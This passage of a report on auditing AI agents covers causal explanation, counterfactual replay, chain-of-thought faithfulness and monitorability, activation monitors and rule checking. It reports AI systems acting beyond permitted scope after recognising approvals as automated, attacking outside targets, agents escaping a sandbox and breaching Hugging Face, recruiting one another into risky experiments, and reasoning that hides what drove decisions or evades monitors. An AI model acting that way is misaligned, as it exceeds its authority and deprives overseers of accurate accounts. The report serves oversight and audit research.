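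A second language model, Muse Spark 1.2, judged a larger set and rated the method's narrative higher on overall quality in 206 of 416 comparisons, equal in 209 and lower in one. But it was more lenient than the human reviewers, approving 83% of the 23 direct narratives that both had rated, compared with their 22%. It did much better when it could compare a narrative with the structured report, catching 14 of the 16 narratives that humans had found unfaithful to the trace. An auditor could use the report in the same way to check an explanation that the audited company has supplied.

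Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that the human sample was small, that all the tasks involved answering questions, and that the method cannot explain anything the log omits. The comparison with direct prompting may also overstate the method's advantage, since every version ran on the same lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger model might need less help.

### Explaining a learned policy

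Neither of these methods requires any knowledge of how the agent chooses its actions. If the agent works in a task with defined states and rewards, an auditor can in principle examine the choice itself. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for getting there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under the best possible behaviour is

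V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

An optimal agent takes the action that reaches this maximum, so its choice depends on the present state and on rewards it might collect many steps later.

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, look for the causes of an action within this calculation. They draw a graph of how each quantity feeds into the chosen action, arrange it in layers, remove whatever cannot affect the action in question, and search the rest for causes. Roughly, a variable is a cause if a different value for it would have changed the action, perhaps with some other variables changed as well. If W is the set of other variables that must change, the responsibility of the cause is

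ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|)

A variable has a responsibility of 1 if changing it alone can change the action, and one half if one other variable must change too.

Their worked example is a robot that earns rewards by reaching goals on a grid and may break down on the way. In one scenario, it can make two more moves before it fails, and it turns left. The time remaining is the most important cause of that turn, with an averaged score of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the robot's location. If it had gone straight to a nearby goal, it would have broken down before arriving.

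In another scenario, Nashed and colleagues gave the robot a small reward for each repair instead of a penalty. The robot made the same move as before, but the value of one of the goals no longer influenced that choice. The robot planned to keep collecting repair rewards indefinitely and would never reach that goal. An auditor who watched only the move would have seen nothing unusual, but the change in its causes pointed to a badly designed objective.

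The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, but a version that uses random sampling stayed fast in the researchers' tests. About 200 people watched clips of a simulated car and ranked seven explanations of each manoeuvre by how well they would help someone understand it. For each type of information the researchers compared, people preferred the causal explanation to one from an older rule of thumb. An older method explained a move to the right by the car's position in the left lane. The causal method added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

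Those rankings only modestly support using the method in an audit, because they record which explanations people liked, not whether readers could predict the car's next move or find a fault in it. Nashed and colleagues also note that the simulation was not very realistic.

Their main method requires a causal model of the task. The method in *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) needs only a model that can predict how a situation will develop, so it is easier to apply where several agents interact. It uses the model to generate alternative versions of events, then compares them to rank the causes of a decision.

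#### Splitting the expected reward by source

Developers often build a reward from several parts, for instance progress, safety and comfort. If the agent learns a separate estimate for each part, an auditor can see what it traded against what. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s and following its learned policy afterwards. With three sources,

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a)

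Take an automated car that has stopped behind a parked truck, with invented values:

| Source of reward | Overtake | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 7 | 3 |
| Risk of collision | −3 | −1 |
| Crossing the centre line | −5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **2** |

The car waits because the total for waiting is 2 and the total for overtaking is −1. The traffic rule against crossing the line decides the outcome. Without that penalty, overtaking would win by 4 to 2, but if the collision row were zero for both actions, waiting would still win by 3 to 2. A passenger would probably assume that the car is waiting because overtaking is too dangerous. If the truck has broken down, the car may wait for a very long time.

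This kind of subtraction assumes that the car would behave as before in every later state. If the developer removed the penalty and retrained the car, its other estimates would change too. The table also contains only what the car expects, so if the car has underestimated the risk of a collision, the explanation will repeat the error.

#### Summaries built from selected states

A learned policy may cover millions of states, and nobody can read a list of what the agent does in each. Some researchers instead show people how the agent behaves in a small number of them. HIGHLIGHTS, an early method of this type, selects states in which the choice of action matters most. A simple measure of importance is the gap between the best and the worst action:

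I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If the car behind the truck has only those two actions, the importance of its state is 2 − (−1) = 3. On an empty road, the values of two lanes might differ by 0.1, and the summary would leave that state out. Nashed and colleagues instead compare trajectories under the agent's policy with trajectories under altered policies to find the decisions that most affect the result.

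Such summaries are better suited to fast failures than slow ones. In the carpenter's case, each of the four requests for another document would have looked almost harmless, so a summary that selects states by importance could easily have skipped them all. An auditor who relies on a summary should at least add some randomly chosen states or some complete runs.

#### Contrastive explanation against an alternative plan

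The auditor might want to know why the agent asked for client contracts on day 37 instead of sending the file to a loan officer. If the agent uses an explicit planner, she can add the alternative as a constraint, rerun the planner, and compare the two plans.

Suppose the planner had predicted that the original plan would produce a fuller file by day 65, and the alternative a thinner one by day 37. If the planner was built to prefer fuller files, this comparison explains its choice. It also shows that the planner's model of the task lacked the 60-day limit, because its original plan ran to day 65, when the application would already have lapsed.

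Baier and colleagues describe a related approach called model reconciliation, in which the explanation addresses how the user's understanding of the task differs from the agent's. Researchers usually assume that the user's understanding is wrong, but in an audit it may well be the agent's, in which case the comparison locates a defect. Baier and colleagues observe that the approach comes from planning research and that very little work has applied it to reinforcement learning, although nothing in principle prevents this.

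### Counterfactual replay

A language-model agent usually has no explicit reward or planner to examine, but an auditor can use counterfactual replay to test whether a different action would have led to a different outcome. She restores a run to a recorded step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue.

Suppose she suspects the carpenter's third request. She restores the file, the agent's memory and the system's date to the morning of day 37. In 20 reruns, she has the agent ask for client contracts, as it originally did. In another 20, she replaces that message with one that asks for the contracts and fresh bank statements together. A program plays the carpenter and draws its reply times from the lender's records of real applicants. The results, which are invented, look like this:

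| Step on day 37 | Application lapsed | File reached a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Changed request | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The share of applications that lapse falls from 90% to 20%. Because she changed only that message and assigned the reruns to the two groups herself, she has causal evidence that comparing existing traces could not provide.

The 20 reruns with the original step are needed because a single run, in which the application lapsed, cannot show how likely that outcome was. If only 5 of the 20 had lapsed, the carpenter might have been unlucky, or the restored conditions might have differed from the real ones. In either case, she could not have blamed the request with much confidence.

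The third request was not necessarily the only cause, since an earlier change or a longer time limit might also have prevented the lapse. The result also applies only to this replacement. A different one, such as sending the file straight to a loan officer, might have worked in all 20 reruns. Deciding which of several such steps caused the failure, and who was responsible for it, takes further argument.

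The method has three practical requirements, and the hardest to meet is an environment that the auditor can restore. She cannot unsend an email to the real carpenter or make him wait another 60 days. She can give the agent the logged replies as long as it repeats its original requests, but the log contains no reply to a new request. Nobody knows how quickly the carpenter would have responded to a request for both documents. The program that simulates him has to use an estimate, and a poor estimate could produce the whole difference between the two groups.

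She also needs the same version of the model, with the same instructions, tools and memory. If the provider has withdrawn that version, a rerun on its successor tests a different system. The rerun might show the problem has gone away, which would be useful for safety, but it could not establish why the carpenter's application lapsed.

Finally, she needs enough reruns, because a language model may act differently each time. With five reruns in each group, she might have seen four lapses in one group and one in the other, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. At 40 reruns per step, testing all four requests would take 160 reruns, and testing every step of a 100-step run would take 4,000. In practice, she would use one of the methods that need less computation to choose a few steps, and replay only those.

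Replay with fresh reply times tells her what usually happens to applicants in this position. The carpenter may care more about what would have happened to him. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper, addresses that narrower question for Markov decision processes. It represents chance at each step by a variable Uₜ and uses the recorded trajectory to work out which values are consistent with what happened:

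P(Uₜ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

An analyst can then change the actions while keeping the chance events of the actual run. If the carpenter was slow to answer because he was working away from home, he stays slow in the alternative version. This is closer to what a dispute over one person's application requires. But the result depends on assumptions about how chance enters the process, and two models that fit the same records equally well can imply different outcomes for the changed actions.

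### What each method needs, and whether an outsider could repeat it

| Method | Access it needs | Question it answers | Could an outside auditor repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault labels across runs (Chaduvula and colleagues) | Many traces with their outcomes, and a judge model | Which faults are more common in failed runs? | Yes, with the same traces and judge |
| Requirements and evidence (Vineis and colleagues) | One detailed trace and the goal | Did the agent act on what it had found out? | Yes, and she can check each citation by hand |
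| Causes in a decision process (Nashed and colleagues) | The model of the task, or at least the learned policy | Which factors would have changed this action? | Only if the developer provides them |
| Reward split by source | Separate reward estimates from training | What did the agent trade against what? | Only if the developer trained and kept them |
| Summary of selected states | The policy, its value estimates and usually a simulator | How does the agent act where the choice matters most? | Only with the developer's system |
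| Contrast with another plan | The planner and its model of the task | What did the agent expect from the alternative? | Yes, if she can run the planner |
| Counterfactual replay | The same model version and a restorable environment | Would a different step have changed the outcome? | Yes, if the operator preserved both; she should get similar rates, not identical runs |

An auditor who receives only execution traces can use the methods in the first two rows. These methods are good for finding suspicious steps and challenging a company's account of a run, but they cannot establish that a step caused the outcome. To establish that, she needs access to the working system or an accurate model of it, and the company under audit normally controls both.

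Even with access, a developer and an auditor could both explain the same action competently and name different causes. Nashed and colleagues compared several versions of their method with a standard attribution method in four simulated environments, and the lists of leading causes differed by roughly 10% to 20% on average. The developer and auditor should therefore agree on the method, including its definition of a cause, before either sees a result.

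*Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues on agents in deployment, argues that regulators should require tracing, monitoring throughout a system's life and a record of where each decision came from. That would give auditors enough for the trace-based methods. Replay would also require a duty to preserve everything a rerun depends on for as long as someone may dispute the outcome. If the lender rents its model from a provider, its contract would have to stop the provider from deleting any version needed for an open case.

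## How far an agent's stated reasoning counts as evidence

Many language models write out their reasons before they act, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. The model generates this text in the same way as its messages and tool calls, and it feeds into whatever the model writes next. Before the carpenter's third request, on day 37, the lending agent might have written: "His income varies from month to month. Client contracts would show what work he has coming. The file isn't complete yet, so I'll ask for them."

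An auditor would want to see the agent's stated reasoning because it is usually the only readable account of what the agent was trying to do. She can also check it. By the lender's own assessment form, the file had been complete for a week, so the agent had either misread the form or was using a different definition of "complete".

An agent's stated reasoning can mislead an auditor in two ways. It may leave out what drove the choice, such as an instruction from the lender to collect as much as possible from self-employed applicants. Or the model may have learned in training what careful reasoning looks like and written the text to satisfy a reader. Developers often reward a model for its final answer alone. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes this for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training rewarded correct and properly formatted answers but did not directly evaluate the reasoning.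 Such training doesn't specifically reward a model for describing its reasons accurately.

### Planting a reason and looking for it in the text

An experimenter can't look up a model's real reason, but she can plant one. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If a model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. The score is

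faithfulness = (runs whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (runs in which the hint changed the answer)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports faithfulness scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an auditor shouldn't treat detail as evidence of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

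Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

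A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it when they answer. However, answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, which could explain part of the gap. Someone who sees only the answers misses most of the acknowledgements.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

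### Reasoning in agents that use tools

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. The test was closer to an auditor's problem than a multiple-choice question, which has one answer and no consequences. Astra worked on difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool response, so Astra could not reach any real system.

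In a subset of runs likely to provoke attacks on outside targets, Astra considered the permitted scope in its reasoning every time but still often went beyond it. It frequently asked the user for permission. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognised them as automated. From the tool calls alone, an investigator would have seen a request, a reply and an action, but could not have known that Astra was aware nobody had approved the action.

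The reasoning was less useful for explaining why Astra attacked. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. AISI could not settle this by reading the reasoning and began further experiments. Changing the instructions gave a clearer result. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

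*Mind the GAP* (2026) proposes an automatic search for runs in which the agent mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The search uses fixed word patterns, so it can miss warnings that are phrased differently, and it requires a model that exposes its reasoning. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be plausible after-the-fact justifications that have no causal effect on the outcome.

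### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

An agent's stated reasoning can reveal misconduct even if it omits some causes of the agent's decisions. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how far people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

In OpenAI's tests, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about a run, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor receives only the agent's reasoning, only its actions, or both. In the cheating example, the monitor's score is the share of cheating runs it flags multiplied by the share of honest runs it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72, and one that flags every run scores zero.

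When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of text. Astra's reasoning was shorter, sometimes almost empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Most, but not all, of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, much as in the hint experiments. Astra's final answers in that set cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. An auditor should read both the reasoning and the final answer, because either may mention an influence that the other leaves out.

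OpenAI also measured how well the models could control their reasoning text, for example by writing it only in lower-case letters. A model that can do this on request might also be able to shape its reasoning to suit a monitor. Astra complied in 60.9% of texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

OpenAI welcomed the lack of this ability in an earlier post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In another, it found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Neither result held for Astra, so an auditor needs figures for the exact model version being audited.

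OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditing techniques need to go beyond the chain of thought, even though Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol and OpenAI's evidence that Astra can escape monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed it to try.

One suspected cause of such declines is training that grades the reasoning itself. If an automated grader penalises a model for writing that it will cheat, the model may learn to stop writing it and go on cheating. OpenAI said in its September training guidelines that automated graders should not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI had accidentally broken this principle before. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's evidence that the mistake had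 not damaged monitorability, and mostly agreed with its analysis.

Hiding the reasoning from graders is probably not enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase this control. It also found that better base models and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

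Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same internal layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written word and the next. OpenAI is quite confident that this did not cause the increase in control. The experts Fortune (2026) spoke to were more worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning.

### Reasoning that a task requires

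The best argument for using stated reasoning in an audit is that a model can't do some tasks without writing out its reasoning. It performs only a limited amount of computation for each token, so to get through a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes between a model that needs to write out its reasoning and one that merely tends to. The tests on Astra support this distinction, as OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text.

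The lending agent's third request would have needed very little reasoning. A model could decide to ask for one more document without writing out any reasoning, so the auditor shouldn't infer much from what its text omits. To plan its requests so that they used up the 60 days, the agent would have had to keep track of dates and likely replies, and the auditor could more reasonably expect to find traces of that. Much of the work companies give to agents needs little reasoning, and a great deal of unfair treatment could occur in that work without appearing in the agent's stated reasoning.

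*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) builds a safety argument on the same distinction. The developer would first show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, then that monitors can detect any dangerous capability that depends on written reasoning. The first part is getting harder to show. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models, and AISI's results suggest the length of task it can manage in this mode may have grown about tenfold.

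An auditor could ask for a similar test of the lending agent. If the agent handles applications just as well with its reasoning turned off, then a factor's absence from its stated reasoning is only weak evidence that the factor didn't affect the decision. She would need OpenAI's help to run this test on Astra, since the company has no plans to offer a setting that turns reasoning off.

Stated reasoning has also exposed misconduct outside planned tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, read agents' reasoning and found that they had been recruiting one another into risky experiments.

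### What would corroborate it

An agent's stated reasoning is best treated as testimony. It may be true, and an admission in it may be valuable, but it doesn't establish what caused the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) similarly distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which can be assessed by reading the recorded texts, from mechanistic faithfulness, which can be assessed only by intervening on the computation. Barez and colleagues ask for sound steps, causal relevance and completeness, and *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reports their finding that current methods often fail all three. Some reasoning is also "performative", a term *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) takes from earlier work, meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

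An admission in an agent's reasoning generally deserves more weight than silence, because the experiments mostly found that reasoning left things out. An admission still needs checking, though. OpenAI's monitor sometimes flagged innocent runs by GPT-5.6 Sol because the reasoning described shortcuts that the model had tried and then undone.

The easiest way to check an agent's stated reasoning is to compare it with the rest of the execution trace. The lending agent wrote that the file was incomplete, but the lender's form shows otherwise. If the agent had written that it would warn the carpenter about the deadline, the auditor could look for the message. If it had claimed to have checked the date of his statements, the tool results would show whether it had opened them.

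Agreement with the trace can't confirm that the agent's stated reason was the real one. The agent said it requested contracts because the applicant's income was irregular. The auditor could test this with counterfactual replay, rerunning the case with a steady income in the file. If the agent asks for contracts just as often, irregular income probably wasn't the cause. She could remove the lender's instruction in another set of reruns. She could also question the agent, since OpenAI found that follow-up questions improve monitorability, though the answers would be further testimony.

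A provider can also look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Engineers train small classifiers to recognise activation patterns that accompany unwanted behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that applies such classifiers to every token a model generates. When a classifier flags a concern, automated investigators examine the tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

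OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded system. The first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident, and the test doesn't show how much the activations contributed.

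Evidence from activations is also statistical. A classifier that responds to "deception" may have learned something that often accompanies deception in its training examples. An auditor should ask how often the classifier raises false alarms on ordinary work like the lender's. Activation evidence has the advantage of not depending on the model writing anything down. A provider that has kept the model and the full text of a run, including the reasoning, can also recompute the activations later.

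*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that anyone who offers reasoning text as evidence should test and report whether it represents the model's decision process. Providers already have some tools for this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score whether a person can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). Several leading models scored highly in 2025, but the researchers warn that these scores don't replace tests against a model that is trying to evade scrutiny. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report their results.

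### Who can obtain the raw reasoning

The lender may be unable to hand over any of this text. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) notes that researchers can read the reasoning of open models directly, but that it is hidden in closed frontier models. Customers may receive a summary instead, and an admission can be lost at this step too. The lender's duty under the AI Act to keep logs doesn't cover reasoning that stays on the provider's servers.

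Even specialist evaluators have lacked access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. Apollo has since agreed to work inside OpenAI for four months, where it will examine, among other things, whether reasoning behind attempts to subvert safeguards would be detectable. According to the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Outsiders may therefore learn what Apollo concluded about the reasoning without being able to read the reasoning itself.

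Providers have commercial reasons to keep an agent's reasoning secret, since a competitor could train its own model on it. Secrecy also has a safety argument, because if every customer could read the reasoning, the provider would be tempted to train it to look presentable, with much the same risk as letting graders see it. Giving auditors and regulators confidential access would largely avoid both problems.

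The lender could ask for a contract that requires the provider to keep the raw reasoning for as long as an applicant can dispute a decision, and to give the lender a fingerprint of each text as the agent writes it. A regulator could later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the text. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts, but only for training runs, not for the systems its customers use. A lender that can't get such terms could run an open model and keep the reasoning itself, though judging by Young's figures, it would need to choose that model carefully.

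## Checking a trajectory against rules

Once the auditor knows what the lending agent did, she has to decide whether it complied with the rules. These may come from a law, the lender's procedures or the instructions given to the agent. Some rules require her to read more of a run than others do.

| What the rule depends on | Example | Can a single step show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden action | The agent must never delete an application | Yes |
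| An order of actions | It may pay an invoice only after a manager approves it | No, the payment looks the same either way |
| A running total | It may spend no more than $250 a day | Only if the step includes the total so far |
| What the user asked for | It may email only people the user mentioned | No, the auditor also needs the request |
| Purpose or fairness | It may not ask some groups of applicants for more documents without good reason | Rarely, and fairness usually takes many runs |

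In *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues illustrate the running total with an invented purchasing agent. The agent may spend up to $100 on any one purchase without approval, and up to $250 a day. In one day it makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the per-purchase limit, but together they cost $270, which exceeds the daily limit. Checking individual purchases more accurately would not catch this, because no single purchase shows the day's total.

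A check can also come too early. In another of their examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, nobody repeats the check, and the system quotes a price automatically. The insurer could move the check to the end, but an account may have several limits on amounts that become final at different stages.

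Sometimes the quantity a rule depends on is open to judgement. The same insurer escalates any account with three or more irregularities, and one account has four. One component decides that two addresses are the same property, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third classes a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial. The account now has one irregularity, and nobody escalates it. An auditor who recounted from the original documents would find four, and could then ask which removals corrected an error and which were judgement calls that the components had no authority to make.

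### An order rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events, and a computer can check such statements against a trace. Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and the company forbids any payment until a manager has approved that invoice. The rule becomes

□ ∀x (pay(x) → ◆ approve(x))

The symbol □ means "at every step", ∀x means "for every invoice x", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier step". In words, whenever the agent pays an invoice, a manager must already have approved that same invoice. Here is the formula applied to a run of five steps:

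| Step | Event | Does the agent pay an invoice? | Has a manager approved it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens invoice A | No | Not relevant | Holds |
| 2 | Manager approves invoice A | No | Not relevant | Holds |
| 3 | Agent pays invoice A | Yes, A | Yes, at step 2 | Holds |
| 4 | Agent opens invoice B | No | Not relevant | Holds |
| 5 | Agent pays invoice B | Yes, B | No | Breach |

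Without the x, the formula would be □ (pay → ◆ approve), and step 5 would pass because a manager had approved something at step 2. A programmer could easily make this mistake, and the company would then appear to be complying.

Other rules can be satisfied by a later step. "Every complete application must go to a loan officer" becomes □ (complete → ◇ forwarded), where ◇ means "now or at some later step". A checker can't find a breach of this rule while the run continues, because the agent might still forward the application. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks such rules only after the run has ended, which would have been too late for the carpenter. If the lender had added a seven-day deadline, a checker could have reported a breach as soon as day 37 had passed, about three weeks before the application lapsed.

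Elkoussy and Perez also combine the results into a compliance score, which is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. An agent that keeps nine trivial rules and breaks one serious one scores 0.9 if all ten have equal weight. An auditor should therefore use the result for each rule, which Elkoussy and Perez's software also reports. In their tests of seven models, every model did worst on the overall order of its tool calls, so it is sensible for an auditor to start with order rules.

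### Where formalising fails

A formula can only refer to events that someone can find in the trace. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Each rule required approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs.

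The logic worked as intended. On 483 recorded attacks from a second benchmark, STAC, three checking programs flagged the same 347. The problem was in AgentDojo's traces, which contained no approvals. The user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule against payment without approval flags every payment.

Even when a user approves an action, the trace may not contain an event called "approval". In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent has to ask before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues found that users had given permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, but always in ordinary sentences, and none of the benchmark's 26 tools recorded an approval. Someone has to turn "yes, go ahead" into an event before the formula can use it, and may get it wrong. The researchers' keyword search for approvals included "ack", which also matched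 the names of unrelated tools for Slack, the messaging service. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Formulas are more useful when a trace contains the relevant details. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flagged only payments to recipients not found in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates came from only 25 ordinary runs, but the reduction in false alarms held across 700 ordinary banking runs by various models.

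Some rules need a more expressive notation than simple temporal logic, which cannot add up numbers. A daily spending limit, for example, requires an extended version. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes the same about similar rules. Rules about where data may be stored are even harder to express, because a file may sit in a folder inside a shared workspace that someone later moves to another country. According to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), first-order temporal logic cannot in general express such nested and changing locations.

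A programmer has to settle the meaning of a vague legal standard before writing it as a formula. "Without undue delay" might become "within seven days", and a file forwarded on day eight would then count as a breach whatever the reason. The lender's rule that only a loan officer may refuse an application also needs interpreting. The formula could cover only explicit refusals, or it could also treat a lapse as a refusal by requiring an officer's decision before any application lapses. Both versions would run without error on the carpenter's trace but give opposite results. A lawyer should make that choice openly, before the auditor runs the check.

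### Conformance checking

Businesses have long compared their records with the way work is supposed to proceed. Conformance checking, a branch of process mining, identifies where a log of events differs from a model of the intended process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main techniques. The first derives separate rules from the model, such as "these two activities exclude each other". The second, token replay, follows the recorded run through the model and marks any step it has to add to continue. The third, alignment, is the current state of the art and finds the permitted sequence closest to what happened.

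Suppose the lender's model for self-employed applicants has five steps: the application arrives, the agent asks for tax returns and an accountant's letter in either order, the file goes to a loan officer, and the officer decides. The best alignment with the carpenter's run is this:

| Recorded run | Lender's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Application arrives | Application arrives | None |
| Agent asks for tax returns | Agent asks for tax returns | None |
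| Agent asks for accountant's letter | Agent asks for accountant's letter | None |
| Agent asks for client contracts | | Inserted |
| Agent asks for new bank statements | | Inserted |
| | File goes to loan officer | Missing |
| | Officer decides | Missing |
| Application lapses | | Inserted |

The run's fitness, or degree of conformance, is 1 minus the cost of this alignment divided by the cost of the worst possible one. If every difference costs 1, the alignment costs 5. In the worst case nothing matches, and all six recorded events and all five model steps count as differences, so

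fitness = 1 − 5/11 ≈ 0.55

The two missing steps reveal the problem that the auditor overlooked when she checked the four requests one at a time. The score is less informative, because a run with five harmless extra lookups would also score 5, even if the file reached an officer promptly. The lender could give a missing decision more weight, but the auditor should still read the individual differences.

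*Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) applied conformance checking to a group of agents that handled coffee orders and found that the ordering agent left out steps. It also found that, across similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time in 13 cases but not in 4 others.

Agents vary their behaviour more than a conventional process model allows for. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), a lightweight open-weight model produced an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls for each type of work, and 44 for one procedure. Many of those sequences may have been acceptable, but a process model with one correct path would flag nearly all of them. Separate rules about what must, may and may not happen therefore usually suit agents better. Elkoussy and Perez based their language on DECLARE, a process-mining system that uses such rules. Conformance checking also needs an accurate process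 model, and many organisations don't have one.

### Language models as judges

For rules that depend on purpose, fairness or the meaning of a message, auditors increasingly use a language model as a judge. They give it the trace and the rule in ordinary words, and ask whether the agent followed the rule. The judge can recognise "yes, go ahead" as approval without a list of keywords, but it can also make mistakes that are hard to predict.

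*PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with two of the paper's authors on 207 checks. The humans found violations in 20% of the checks, and the judge in 77%. The judge missed 4 violations and raised 121 false alarms. The accuracy of a judge's alarms also varies with the type of rule. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), 68% of a judge's alarms about authorisation were correct, compared with 39% of its alarms about confidentiality.

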